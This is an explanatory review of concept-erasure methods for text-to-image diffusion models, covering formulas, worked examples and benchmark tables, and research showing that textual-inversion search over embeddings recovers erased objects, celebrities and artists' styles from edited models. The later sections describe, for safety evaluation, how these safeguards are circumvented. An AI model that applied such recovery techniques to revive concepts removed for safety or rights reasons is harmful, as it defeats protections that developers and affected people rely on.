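ESD steers images away from a concept but doesn't specify what should replace it. *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kumari, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) has the user choose an anchor concept that is broader than the target or similar to it, such as cat for Grumpy Cat, robot for R2D2, fish for Nemo, or painting for Van Gogh. Training then makes the model respond to a prompt for the target as it would to a prompt for the anchor.

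In formal terms, Concept Ablation minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the pictures for the anchor prompt c and those for the target prompt c\*. Each denoising step draws from a normal distribution of fixed width, and for two such distributions the divergence depends only on the distance between their centres. The whole expression therefore reduces to a difference between two noise predictions,

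‖ε(z_t, c) − ε(z_t, c\*)‖²,

with a weight for each step, where z_t is a picture of the anchor with noise added. If the model predicts (0.3, 0.5) for "painting", then (0.3, 0.5) becomes the target for "painting in the style of Van Gogh". ESD's target in the earlier example was (−0.2, 0.6), on the far side of the unprompted prediction.

Kumari and colleagues used the model itself to generate the training pictures. For Grumpy Cat, they asked ChatGPT for 200 prompts about cats, generated 1,000 pictures from them, and then replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in the prompts. To save memory, they used the model being trained, rather than a frozen copy, to compute the anchor prediction (the one for "cat"), without passing gradients through it. This works only if the model's predictions for "cat" stay stable, and they could change during training because every prompt about Grumpy Cat also contains the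 word "cat". To keep them stable, Kumari and colleagues added standard diffusion training on the anchor pictures, which ESD lacks.

They also tried two simpler objectives. One trained the model on mismatched pairs, such as a caption about Grumpy Cat with a picture of some other cat, and took longer to work. The other maximised the ordinary training loss on the target concept, which increasingly produced noise and harmed closely related concepts. Erasing R2D2 this way also made the model worse at drawing BB8, another *Star Wars* robot.

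Kumari and colleagues report about five minutes per concept. Their appendix gives three minutes per 100 training steps on two A6000 processors, and 100 steps were enough when they trained only the cross-attention layers. The five-minute figure probably excludes most of the time spent generating the 1,000 pictures. Moon and colleagues measured 59.6 minutes on one processor, including data preparation, which is a little over half of ESD's time.

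The side effects were mild by the reported measures. FID on COCO rose from 16.35 to 16.99 on average, and the model could still draw other cat breeds after Grumpy Cat was removed. The method also nearly eliminated copies of memorised training images for eight prompts known to trigger them. The original model produced a near-copy 60.1 percent of the time, and the edited models did so 0.3 percent of the time. The anchors in this test were paraphrases of the prompt that rarely led to the copy. The method could also remove a combination of concepts. After editing, prompts for "kids with guns" produced children without guns, but the model could still draw guns when prompted for them separately.

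However, redirecting one name doesn't stop other prompts from producing the concept. After the removal of Van Gogh, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced his painting, and Kumari and colleagues had to erase it separately. A variant that trained on pictures in Van Gogh's style, instead of ordinary paintings, did remove it. Pictures in the style of Monet sometimes became slightly worse. With only the word embeddings trained, a user could still get Van Gogh's style by misspelling his name as "Van Gough". Training the denoiser's cross-attention layers prevented this.

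### Forget-Me-Not: turning down attention

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forget-Me-Not*, put no restriction on what the denoiser predicts and train directly on its attention. Collected over all locations in the picture, the cross-attention weights for one word form a map of where that word has its influence. Forget-Me-Not adds noise to a reference picture of the concept, runs the denoiser on it, and takes the maps A that belong to the concept's words in every cross-attention layer. The loss is the sum of their squares,

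L = Σ ‖A‖²,

and training reduces it. Because the weights at each location add up to one, attention that leaves "Elon Musk" has to go to the other words in the prompt.

The method needs a few reference pictures, which the model can generate itself. Zhang and colleagues report that it can erase a concept in as few as 35 steps, or about 30 seconds. If a concept is hard to name, the user can first learn an embedding from the pictures and suppress attention to the embedding instead.

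Zhang and colleagues offer weaker evidence than there is for the other two methods, and much of it is sample pictures. They erased Elon Musk and Taylor Swift together from one model and saw minor changes of pose and style in pictures of Bill Gates and of men in general. In another test, they trained on eight pictures of naked people, after which the prompt "a photo of naked" produced clothed people or other scenes. These samples look good, but they can't replace a count over thousands of prompts.

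Zhang and colleagues report only one numerical measure, the memorization score. To compute it, they find the embedding that best reproduces pictures of the concept in a given model, then compare it with the embedding of the concept's name. After fine-tuning, the similarity fell from 0.943 to 0.848 for Musk and from 0.916 to 0.684 for Van Gogh. A lower score means that the two embeddings are less similar, but the model might still draw Musk from the new one. The measure fits their definition of forgetting as separating a concept's prompts from its visual content, which is a weaker goal than removing the content.

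Forget-Me-Not was also sensitive to its training settings. When Zhang and colleagues trained the whole denoiser instead of only its cross-attention layers, the model sometimes collapsed before it had forgotten the concept. A learned embedding helped with some concepts but failed with "airplane". They acknowledge that abstract concepts remain difficult and that the settings may need adjusting by hand for each concept. This adjustment could take much longer than the training itself, which takes thirty seconds. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), which tested Forget-Me-Not, describes trying different settings until the method worked. The final settings were five training steps for artistic styles and 100 or more passes for objects and people.

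### The three methods side by side

The original papers used different concepts and measures, so they can't settle which method is best. *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026) lists all three on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark that combines objects with painting styles. The task here was to erase an object:

| Method | Erased object gone | Other objects still recognised | Styles still recognised |
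| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESD | 92% | 56% | 44% |
| Concept Ablation | 47% | 90% | 82% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 46% | 91% | 73% |

ESD removed the object almost every time and badly damaged the rest of the model. Concept Ablation and Forget-Me-Not did much less damage but left the object in more than half of the pictures.

George and colleagues found a similar pattern for objects, with a smaller gap in erasure. ESD-u erased 74 percent and Concept Ablation 61 percent, while their accuracy on related concepts was 58 and 91 percent, respectively. For artistic styles, Concept Ablation erased 86 percent, compared with 55 and 70 percent for the two versions of ESD, and preserved related styles about as well as ESD-x. An anchor seems to suit styles particularly well, perhaps because "painting" is such an obvious replacement for "painting by Van Gogh". George and colleagues note the drawback that someone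 has to choose the anchor, and a fixed choice can be unstable or introduce its own bias.

### The belief that erasure was permanent

Gandikota and colleagues presented permanence as ESD's main advantage over output filters and steering. They write in the abstract that the erasure "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". In the introduction they say more carefully that users cannot "easily" circumvent it, but they also describe the edited weights as safe to distribute. Companies that wanted to publish a model had lacked this kind of protection.

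The argument behind the claim was partly right. An ESD model has no separate safeguard for a user to remove, so nobody can switch the erasure off. But the concept could still remain somewhere in the weights. The experiments did not test for this, because they used ordinary prompts written by people who were not trying to defeat an erasure.

Kumari and colleagues took the opposite view in the same month, warning that their method does not stop someone who has the weights from putting the concept back, and that even a user without the weights might use automated search to find a prompt that revives it. By August, *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* had refuted the claim of permanence. Two of ESD's creators, Gandikota and David Bau, later co-wrote *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, which classes ESD among the methods that steer a model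 away from a concept and may leave its knowledge of the concept intact.

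## From August 2023: editing the weights with a formula in seconds

ESD took 1,000 training steps to change what the denoiser does with a name. The denoiser's key and value matrices in cross-attention can be edited without training. They only multiply each word's embedding, so a developer who specifies the output for each embedding can calculate the new matrices directly. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduced UCE, an erasure method based on this calculation.

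### Solving for the matrix

Take one of these matrices and call it W_old. The user supplies a list E of concepts to erase, each with an anchor, and a retain set P. Write c_i for the embedding of a concept in E, c_i\* for its anchor's and c_j for that of a retained concept. The new matrix W should give "Kelly McKernan" the output that "art" used to get, and it should leave the outputs of retained concepts as they were. Usually no matrix can do all of this exactly, so UCE minimises the total squared error:

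Σ_E ‖W c_i − W_old c_i\*‖² + Σ_P ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖².

This is least squares, the method commonly used to fit a line to scattered points. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero and collecting the terms with W on one side gives

W N = Σ_E W_old c_i\* c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old c_j c_jᵀ, where N = Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ.

Multiplying both sides by the inverse of N gives the solution:

W = (Σ_E W_old c_i\* c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old c_j c_jᵀ) N⁻¹.

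N has an inverse only if the listed embeddings span the whole embedding space. Short lists don't, so UCE adds a retention term for every coordinate axis. An earlier method, TIME, which changed a model's default assumptions (such as that roses are red), was equivalent to using only these axis terms for retention. These terms penalize all changes to the matrix equally, so an edit that made doctors female could also affect teachers. UCE's main addition was the retain set of named concepts.

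The calculation is fast because it uses no images. The program runs the text encoder on some names, adds up products of embeddings and inverts one matrix, which has 768 rows in Stable Diffusion 1.4. N doesn't contain W_old, so the same inverse works for the key and value matrices of every layer. Gandikota and colleagues reported that the edit takes under a minute. Li, Wang and colleagues later measured 1.5 seconds for ten celebrities and 2.1 seconds for a hundred in *SPEED* (2025).

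### An example with two numbers per embedding

Let W_old be the identity matrix, which returns every vector unchanged. The concept to erase is (1, 0), its anchor is (0, 1), and the retain set contains only (0.6, 0.8). Without the axis terms, which aren't necessary here, the formula gives a matrix W with rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). W sends (1, 0) exactly to (0, 1) and leaves (0.6, 0.8) unchanged.

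But (0, 1), which is not in the retain set, moves to (0.75, 0.25). This is a bad side effect because (0, 1) is the anchor, and its new output is closer to the erased concept's old output than to its own old output.

This happens because the edit adds a multiple of one fixed vector, (−1, 1), to every output. For an input (x₁, x₂), the multiple is x₁ − 0.75x₂, which is 1 for the erased concept, 0 for the retained one and −0.75 for (0, 1). *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows that UCE works this way whenever it erases a single concept c. The fixed vector is then W_old(c\* − c), and the edit adds cᵀN⁻¹p times this vector to the output for an input p. The more p resembles c, as measured by N⁻¹, the more its output changes, and this can affect even concepts in the retain set.

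The example also shows how a model can still produce an output after it has been erased. W is invertible, and the input (−1/3, 4/3) now produces (1, 0). If the rest of the denoiser still draws a Van Gogh when it receives (1, 0), anyone who can supply that input gets a Van Gogh. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* distinguishes methods that avoid a concept from those that destroy it, and UCE's formula can do either, depending on the retain set. If the retain set contains (0, 1) instead of (0.6, 0.8), the rows of W are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and no input produces (1, 0) any more, but (0.6, 0.8) is changed to (0, 1.4).

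Like this example, real edits use a linear map, affect unlisted concepts and leave the erased outputs reachable through other inputs. Real key and value matrices are not square, so they have no strict inverse. But UCE's solution always equals W_old M, where M is a square matrix. If M has an inverse, the input M⁻¹c now gives exactly the output that the erased concept c gave before the edit.

The example has only two requirements in two dimensions, so both can hold exactly, but real lists of requirements force a compromise. Adding UCE's axis terms at full weight forces one here too. The erased concept then moves only to (0.55, 0.45), the retained one drifts to (0.44, 0.96), and the unlisted one moves much less than before, to (0.13, 0.87).

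A real model also has key and value matrices in many layers, as well as other layers that cross-attention edits don't change. Its text encoder gives a word a different embedding in every sentence, and perhaps no ordinary prompt would produce the equivalent of (−1/3, 4/3). But an attacker can learn a suitable embedding from images, as *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* did against UCE the same month.

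### How well UCE worked

On the Imagenette objects, UCE erased the target class more thoroughly than ESD-u and preserved the others better, even without a retain set. Average accuracy on the erased class fell from 78.2 to 2.6 percent with UCE, compared with 12.6 percent for ESD-u. Accuracy on the other nine classes rose from 78.2 to 79.8 percent with UCE but fell to 63.2 percent with ESD-u. A single UCE edit that erased all ten classes reduced accuracy to 4.0 percent.

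UCE was weaker against nudity, as was ESD-x, which also edits only cross-attention. UCE reduced the number of flagged images for the I2P prompts by 49 percent, compared with 64 percent for ESD-u.

Zhang and colleagues got worse results for objects. After UCE erased golf balls, a classifier still recognised them in 56 percent of images, and recognition of the other classes fell by 6.7 points on average. They traced the remaining golf balls to UCE's code, which redirects only the last word of a name. With "sphere" as the anchor, the model in effect received "golf sphere" and kept drawing golf balls. The choice of anchor probably matters a lot, since Gandikota and colleagues had reported 0.8 percent for the same object.

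For artists, Gandikota and colleagues took 1,000 names, erased some of them and put the rest in the retain set. The results on COCO captions were:

| Artists erased | CLIP score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.32 | 14.49 |
| 10 | 31.48 | 15.56 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 |

The model broke somewhere between 100 and 500 erasures. The retain set shrank as the list of targets grew, so the test can't separate the harm of erasing more artists from the harm of protecting fewer. Protection clearly mattered in another experiment, where Gandikota and colleagues erased only ten artists but had to retain at least 500 others to keep interference with the remaining styles close to zero. Someone has to supply those hundreds of names before running the calculation, which itself takes seconds.

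### Erasing a hundred people

Li and colleagues tested several methods, including their own, SPEED, on lists of celebrities. An automatic detector counted how often it recognised the erased people and 100 others in the pictures:

| Method | 10 erased: targets recognised | Others recognised | Time | 100 erased: targets recognised | Others recognised | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
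| Original model | 92.0% | 89.7% | – | 90.2% | 89.7% | – |
| Concept Ablation | 60.8% | 77.9% | 900 s | 42.9% | 58.8% | 9,000 s |
| UCE | 0.2% | 71.2% | 1.5 s | 0.0% | 20.9% | 2.1 s |
| MACE | 1.6% | 87.7% | 207 s | 4.8% | 80.2% | 1,736 s |
| SPEED | 1.8% | 89.1% | 3.8 s | 5.9% | 85.5% | 5.0 s |

UCE erased all 100 targets, but also most of the other people. RECE, a 2024 extension of UCE designed to resist attacks, did about as badly. The UCE model's CLIP score on COCO captions fell from 26.5 to 13.5, so its pictures of everyday scenes hardly matched their captions. Li and colleagues explain that UCE balances error on the targets against error on the retain set, so the retain-set error never reaches zero and accumulates as targets are added.

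MACE, short for "mass concept erasure", does much better by combining formulas with a little training. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) observe that the text encoder spreads a word's meaning over the rest of the prompt. When they replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the marker that ends the prompt, the model still drew a puppy. MACE therefore first applies a formula much like UCE's to the surrounding words. In a prompt about an airplane, it gives those words the keys and values they would have had if the prompt had contained "sky" instead of "airplane".

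It then deals with the name itself. The model generates eight pictures of each target, and a segmentation program outlines the object in them. Training reduces the attention that the target's words receive inside the outline, whereas Forget-Me-Not reduces it across the whole picture. The training changes only a LoRA, a pair of narrow matrices whose product is added to the frozen weights. It concentrates on the later, less noisy stages of generation because the early stages form a vague face that could be anyone's, and changing them to remove Paul Walker could also damage pictures of other people named Paul.

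A hundred LoRAs interfere with one another if the developer averages them. Lu and colleagues instead solve another least-squares problem. They look for one matrix that maps each target's words to the output of that target's own LoRA and maps a set of protected embeddings to their original outputs. By default, these embeddings come from COCO captions, and users can add others from a particular domain.

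Each target concept needs its own training, so the total time grows with the number of concepts. Upman and colleagues cite 544 seconds for ten concepts, more than twice Li and colleagues' figure, but 303 of those seconds went into preparing data, which Li and colleagues may not have counted. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) calls MACE computationally expensive and notes that its training is specific to diffusion models, whereas UCE works on any generator with linear cross-attention projections.

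MACE also preserves some related concepts poorly. After erasing Snoopy with each method, Li and colleagues computed the FID between the original and edited models' pictures of Mickey Mouse, where zero means no change. MACE scored 106 and UCE scored 25. This may be partly because COCO captions have little to do with cartoon characters.

### A trained add-on for comparison

Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, leave the original weights alone and train a small addition for each concept, called an SPM. Where a layer used to calculate Wx, it now calculates

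Wx + (rᵀx) s,

where r and s are trained vectors. The change has the same form as the UCE edit in the example, where r was (1, −0.75) and s was (−1, 1). But training can place an SPM in many kinds of layer and judge it by the denoiser's noise prediction, while UCE considers only the output of one matrix at a time. Each SPM adds about 0.05 percent to the model's size.

Two mechanisms protect other concepts. During training, Lyu and colleagues draw random embeddings, preferring those unlike the target, and penalise any change in the noise predictions for them. These embeddings cover far more of the space than a list of names can, and they rarely include close synonyms of the target, which should change. During generation, a gate multiplies the SPM's effect by the larger of the prompt's similarity to the target and the share of the target's name that appears in the prompt. A long description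 of a night sky "in the style of Van Gogh" has a similarity of only 0.46 to "Van Gogh", but it contains the whole name, so the SPM works at full strength.

Training SPMs is slow, taking 72,867 seconds (about 20 hours) for ten concepts in the comparison that Upman and colleagues cite. A developer can reuse them in other models derived from Stable Diffusion without retraining, which makes the training time easier to justify. SPM preserved other concepts better than MACE did. After Snoopy was erased, the FID for Mickey was 33 with SPM and 118 with MACE. However, anyone who downloads the model can leave the add-on out.

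### Making the protection exact

SPEED replaces UCE's compromise with the strict rule that the change to the matrix must have no effect on the retained embeddings. If C is the matrix whose columns are these embeddings, the change Δ must satisfy ΔC = 0. Li and colleagues find the directions perpendicular to every column of C, which they call the null space, and let Δ act only on those. A formula again finds the best match to the anchors within this constraint.

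Every independent embedding in the retain set leaves one fewer free direction for the edit. The two-number example has one free direction left after retaining (0.6, 0.8), and retaining a second independent vector would make any edit impossible. With a long retain list, the exact null space becomes too small, so the program has to treat some directions as free although they aren't. In practice, when the strict rule was used by itself to erase Van Gogh, it gave an average FID of 50.4 for four other painters, worse than UCE's 44.5.

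Li and colleagues therefore choose the retain set more carefully. They first calculate an edit with no protection and check how far it would move each retained concept. They drop the concepts that would move less than average, since protecting them uses up dimensions for little benefit. They then create variants of the remaining embeddings by adding noise in directions that the original matrix nearly ignores, so the variants keep a similar meaning. Finally, they fix the outputs for the empty prompt and for the marker that starts every prompt, because all pictures depend on them. These steps reduced the average FID from 50.4 to 29.4, and the filtering contributed most.

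SPEED preserves other celebrities better than MACE in about 1/350 of the time, as the last row of the celebrity table shows. Recognition of those celebrities still fell by about four points after 100 erasures. SPEED also erases less forcefully than RECE. It lowered the CLIP score for Snoopy from 28.5 to 23.5, while RECE lowered it to 18.4. Li and colleagues argue that scores below theirs mostly reflect over-erasure, which harms other concepts without meaningfully improving removal of the target.

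The double projections (DP) of Zhang and colleagues, published in April 2026, use the same strict rule. Let the columns of U be perpendicular unit vectors that span the free directions, and let x = Uᵀc be the part of the target that lies in them. The change to the matrix is then

ΔW = W_old (c\* − c) xᵀUᵀ / ‖x‖².

For the two-number example, this formula gives the same matrix as UCE, so the methods differ only when the requirements conflict. Protecting a vector close to the target makes the edit move unlisted vectors further. If the retained vector is (0.96, 0.28), which is much closer to the target, x shrinks from 0.8 to 0.28 and the edit has to be stronger to compensate. The unlisted vector (0, 1) then moves to (3.43, −2.43) instead of (0.75, 0.25).

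DP's other projection can make the edit gentler. It constructs the anchor from several safe concepts, by finding the combination of their embeddings that comes closest to the target. When Zhang and colleagues erased "church" from Flux with "factory" as the only anchor, a classifier still saw a church in 12 percent of the pictures. With "tower" and "factory" together it saw one in 3 percent, and the damage to other classes was slightly smaller too. Their main experiments used single anchors, so that UCE and DP would have the same targets:

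| Model and method | Erased object still recognised | Average loss on other classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, ESD | 7.2% | 19.5 points |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, UCE | 7.8% | 6.7 points |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, DP | 0.8% | 2.4 points |
| Flux, UCE | 23.9% | 2.2 points |
| Flux, DP | 1.0% | 0.6 points |

Both formulas run in a few seconds. Flux has no separate cross-attention to edit, so Zhang and colleagues applied the formulas to the layer that produces the word embeddings.

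DP caused some loss even though, in theory, its rule protects the other classes exactly. The rule holds for a concept's bare embedding, but the text encoder adds information about the word's position and mixes in the words around it, so "church" in the middle of a sentence is not quite the vector that the rule protects. Editing the embedding layer avoids this because the change comes before the encoder adds position and context. This probably explains the smaller losses on Flux. To see whether the protection extends beyond the retain set, Zhang and colleagues erased "cassette player" from Flux and tested seven further classes, including airliners and volleyballs. DP lost 0.4 points on average, and UCE lost 4.4. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one target, and most of the seven classes are very unlike a cassette player.

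*Empty SPACE* (2026) applies a UCE-like formula repeatedly to produce a sparse matrix, in which most entries are zero.

### Correcting the values during generation

Upman and colleagues, whose method CARE appeared in July 2026, leave the weights alone and correct the values in cross-attention as the model generates a picture. They build on AdaVD, a 2025 method that records the target's value vector t and subtracts from each value v in the prompt the part that points along t. CARE subtracts along a different direction, d:

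v_new = v − δ (⟨d, v⟩ / ⟨d, d⟩) d, where d = (BᵀB / M + γI)⁻¹ t.

The angle brackets denote the inner product. The gate δ is close to zero unless v resembles t, so most prompts pass through almost unchanged. The rows of B are the values of M retained concepts, where M is usually six. Multiplying t by the inverse shrinks what t shares with these concepts, such as the general structure of a face, and leaves mostly what is specific to the target. The number γ controls the strength of this shrinking. When γ is very large, CARE becomes AdaVD.

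Protecting retained values better can weaken the erasure. Suppose the target t is (1, 0), the only retained value is (0.6, 0.8), and the gate is fully open. AdaVD turns the retained value into (0, 0.8), a large change, while CARE with γ = 0.2 turns it into (0.49, 0.86). But AdaVD reduces the target to (0, 0), whereas CARE leaves (0.25, 0.43), which is about half the target's original length.

CARE needs 1.2 seconds of preparation and adds 0.7 percent to the time per picture compared with AdaVD. Its preservation figures are far better than those of the trained methods. These are FIDs between pictures made before and after an erasure:

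| Method | Snoopy erased: Mickey | Snoopy erased: dog | Bruce Lee erased: Tom Cruise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MACE | 118.0 | 43.3 | 71.2 |
| SPM | 33.1 | 19.6 | 28.5 |
| AdaVD | 5.7 | 2.3 | 13.1 |
| CARE | 4.4 | 2.0 | 5.9 |

AdaVD had already achieved most of the improvement over MACE and SPM, so the gate probably contributed more than the new direction. CARE also erased Snoopy and Bruce Lee more thoroughly than AdaVD, judging by their CLIP scores. But when Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy and Mickey together, Mickey's score fell only to 22.6, compared with 19.9 for AdaVD.

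SpongeBob's CLIP score is harder to reconcile with the low FIDs. It fell from 27.3 to 22.7 after CARE erased Snoopy, half as much as Snoopy's own score did, while AdaVD left it at 27.3. Upman and colleagues treat the CLIP scores of retained concepts as secondary, but a fall of this size would normally mean that the pictures no longer match their prompts well. It may be an error in the data, since SpongeBob scored 27.2 when the team erased Snoopy and Mickey together.

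Erasure is sensitive to γ. With Bruce Lee as the target, γ = 0.1 left the CLIP score at 30.0, almost as if nothing had been erased, while γ = 0.2 lowered it to 17.2. CARE also did worst when the retained people resembled the target, because protecting them protected the target too. SPEED, in contrast, protects the concepts that an edit would disturb most.

Upman and colleagues did not test CARE against attacks, which another training-free method from the same month was designed to withstand.

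## August 2023: erased concepts recovered from unchanged weights

Gandikota and colleagues had described ESD's erasure as permanent, even against users who have the weights. Five months later, Minh Pham and colleagues at New York University challenged that claim in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*. Without changing the edited models' weights, they searched for inputs other than the concept's name that would still produce the concept. They found such inputs for all seven erasure methods they tested, and concluded that erasing a concept after training gives "a false sense of security".

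Their list includes all seven erasure methods for Stable Diffusion that they knew of by 19 September 2023. The negative prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion only steer generation. The other five change the weights: ESD, UCE, Concept Ablation, Forget-Me-Not and Selective Amnesia.

Selective Amnesia, by Alvin Heng and Harold Soh, makes deliberate use of the tendency of neural networks to forget old material when they learn something new. It trains the model to respond to the concept's name with pictures of something else, such as middle-aged people in place of Brad Pitt. To protect other concepts, it continues to train on pictures of them and adds a penalty for changing important weights,

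λ Σ (Fᵢ / 2) (θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²,

where θᵢ\* is the original value of weight i, θᵢ its new value, and Fᵢ an estimate of how strongly the model's predictions depend on it. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

### Looking for another "word"

Every word has an embedding, but most possible embeddings don't belong to any word. *Textual inversion*, a technique from *An Image is Worth One Word* (2022), personalises a model by finding a new embedding for something shown in a few pictures. It looks for the embedding that lets the model best predict the noise added to those pictures. The weights stay frozen, and the user can put the new embedding into sentences like an ordinary word.

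Pham and colleagues applied the same kind of search to the edited models, using pictures of the erased concepts from the web. They reasoned that if a model had really lost a concept, no embedding should bring it back. An embedding might do so because an edited matrix can still give the old output for a different input, as the two-number matrix example for UCE showed.

To test objects, they erased each of the ten Imagenette classes with each method and generated 500 pictures per class, first with the object's name and then with the learned embedding. They classified the pictures with ResNet-50, a separately trained image-recognition network, and counted a picture only if the top prediction was the erased class. The original model averaged 77.9 percent.

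| Method | Recognised when prompted by name | Recognised with the learned embedding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ESD | 0.2% | 60.1% |
| UCE | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Concept Ablation | 0.04% | 45.5% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9% | 44.6% |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6% | 40.3% |
| Negative prompt | 28.6% | 76.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | 23.0% | 79.5% |
| Average of all seven | 9.9% | 57.9% |

When prompts used only the erased concept's name, the methods that edit weights worked very well. ESD did better than in its original paper, perhaps because the training settings differed. With the learned embeddings instead of the name, the ESD models reached about three quarters of the original model's accuracy.

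Recovery varied widely between objects, which the averages don't show. For ESD, recognition of parachutes rose from 0 to 94.2 percent, close to the original model's 96.2, but recognition of golf balls reached only 28.6 percent. Cassette players were recognized in only 6.2 percent of pictures, but the rate for the original model was just 6.4 percent, so the low figure is not evidence that ESD erased them successfully.

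The two steering methods are a useful baseline because they leave the weights unchanged, so the concept is still in the model. The search recovered it almost completely with these methods, but recovered less from the five edited models. The edits may have weakened the concept itself or made a suitable embedding harder to find, and the table doesn't show which.

A low recovery rate can also be a sign of damage. The search recovered neither churches nor English springers after Forget-Me-Not had erased them, but Pham and colleagues found that these models also drew unrelated things badly. Some models that resisted the search for Van Gogh's style produced visual artefacts instead. Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum setting was the hardest steering to overcome, but it could change the whole content of a picture.

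The results for people and styles were similar. Averaged over the seven methods, a celebrity detector recognised Brad Pitt or Angelina Jolie in about 8 percent of pictures when prompts used their names and about 66 percent when prompts used learned embeddings. The figure for the original model was 90.9 percent. For artists' styles, 50 people rated the likeness from 1 to 5, as in the original ESD study. Learned embeddings raised the average rating from 1.31 to 3.7, which was higher than the rating for the original model's imitations.

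### Did the search teach the model something new?

That last result is suspicious because, if the recovered pictures looked more like the artist's work than the original model's did, some of the likeness presumably came from the example pictures. The purpose of textual inversion is to capture concepts that the user supplies. Even a model that had entirely lost the concept of a parachute might draw one if an embedding could describe a fabric canopy with cords. In that case the experiment would show only that the model could still draw fabric and cords.

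Pham and colleagues ran two controls to address this objection, since a search that could produce any concept would defeat even perfect filtering of the training data. For the first, they looked for four film characters in LAION-5B, Stable Diffusion's training data. They found many copies of pictures of Sonic and Miles Morales, few of Gwen Stacy and none of Spider-Man 2099. They then ran textual inversion on the unedited model for all four characters, and it worked much worse for Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099.

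For the second control, they trained two small diffusion models from scratch so that they could control all the training data. Both models used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but every 0 was left out of the data for one of them. Textual inversion then reproduced 0 less well in that model than in the other.

Both results support the view that the search depends on what a model has learned. If the search could teach a model any concept from a few examples, scarcity in the training data should have made little difference. But the evidence consists of sample pictures, with no recognition rates to compare with the 60 percent for ESD, and "worse" results could still be partial successes. The film test covers only four characters, who differ in more than how often they appear in the data, and a digit is far simpler than a photograph. A direct control would train Stable Diffusion without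 parachutes and run the same search and classifier on it, but that would require the retraining that erasure is supposed to avoid.

A team that included three of ESD's creators later trained an image generator from scratch on about nine million photographs (Ren, Materzyńska et al., *Opt-In Art*, 2024). They had filtered out paintings, drawings and other art, and in a hand-checked sample of 10,000 remaining images, fewer than 1 percent contained any. They also replaced CLIP with a text encoder trained only on text, so that the encoder could not supply knowledge of what paintings look like. Textual inversion with Van Gogh's paintings reproduced his style in Stable Diffusion 1.4 but not in the new model.

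The same model readily learned artists' styles once Ren and colleagues let training change its weights. They used 9 to 50 paintings for each of 17 artists, and 76 percent of the time raters preferred the resulting style to that of Stable Diffusion prompted with the artist's name. So searching for an input does differ from training the weights. Pham and colleagues had ruled out training because anyone can restore a concept by training on enough pictures of it, whatever the model knew before. However, Ren and colleagues tested the search on only one style and again show the outcome only in pictures. Their model also had a different text encoder and far less training data than Stable Diffusion, which might have made the search less effective in general.

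*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, which Pham co-wrote, reports recovery rates for ten objects and three styles. Textual inversion brought back the erased concept in 71.2 percent of pictures after UCE, but in 0.6 percent after gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make pictures of the concept less likely. Gradient ascent also seriously damaged the model. Recognition of unrelated concepts was 52.2 percent, compared with 75.0 percent after UCE. Still, the model could draw about half of the unrelated concepts and almost none of the erased ones, so textual inversion can't teach every working model to draw whatever is in the example pictures. The recovery rate for ESD-u was 31.8 percent, about half the rate Pham and colleagues found in 2023, so the rates evidently depend on the set-up.

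In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for a starting noise instead of an embedding, and tested this on an untrained denoiser with random weights. A standard search still reproduced Van Gogh's style in 48 percent of cases and Taylor Swift in 86 percent. Resemblance alone therefore doesn't prove that a model has retained a concept, whether the search is for a noise or an embedding. These false recoveries fell to zero only after the researchers added a constraint that keeps the search close to the normal course of diffusion.

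A search over starting noise has much more freedom than a search over embeddings, because the noise contains as many numbers as the latent and can carry most of a particular picture. An embedding is far smaller and has to work from many random starts. Pham and colleagues also placed their learned embeddings in new scenes, and the edited models handled these about as well as the original did, which makes it unlikely that the embeddings merely stored the example pictures. Most of the recovered content was probably already in the edited models, although no experiment has measured how much the examples contributed.

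### Filtering inputs instead of removing knowledge

Pham and colleagues believe that the methods were, in effect, filtering inputs. The edited weights of an ESD or UCE model suppress the concept when the prompt contains its name or related phrases, but other inputs can still produce it. This is a little like checking the prompt for forbidden words, although no component of the model does that.

Pham and colleagues explain this with probabilities. Let P(x | y) be the probability that the model generates picture x when it receives input y. Erasure methods reduce this probability for a few chosen inputs. Removing the concept altogether would mean reducing the overall probability,

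P(x) = Σ P(y) P(x | y),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. Imagine a model with only three inputs, all equally common. The word "parachute" gives a parachute with probability 0.96, an obscure embedding gives one with probability 0.94, and the word "church" never does. The overall probability is 0.63. If an edit reduces the first number to 0 and leaves the others alone, a test of the word "parachute" will report perfect erasure, but the overall probability is still 0.31. An attacker can do even better than this average suggests, since nobody forces them to choose inputs at random. They can use the obscure embedding every time and get a parachute in 94 percent of attempts.

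Nobody can compute the sum for a real model because there are too many inputs. That helps explain why methods as different as ESD, UCE and Forget-Me-Not share the same weakness. All three start from the concept's name and rely on the change spreading to other inputs that produce the same images.

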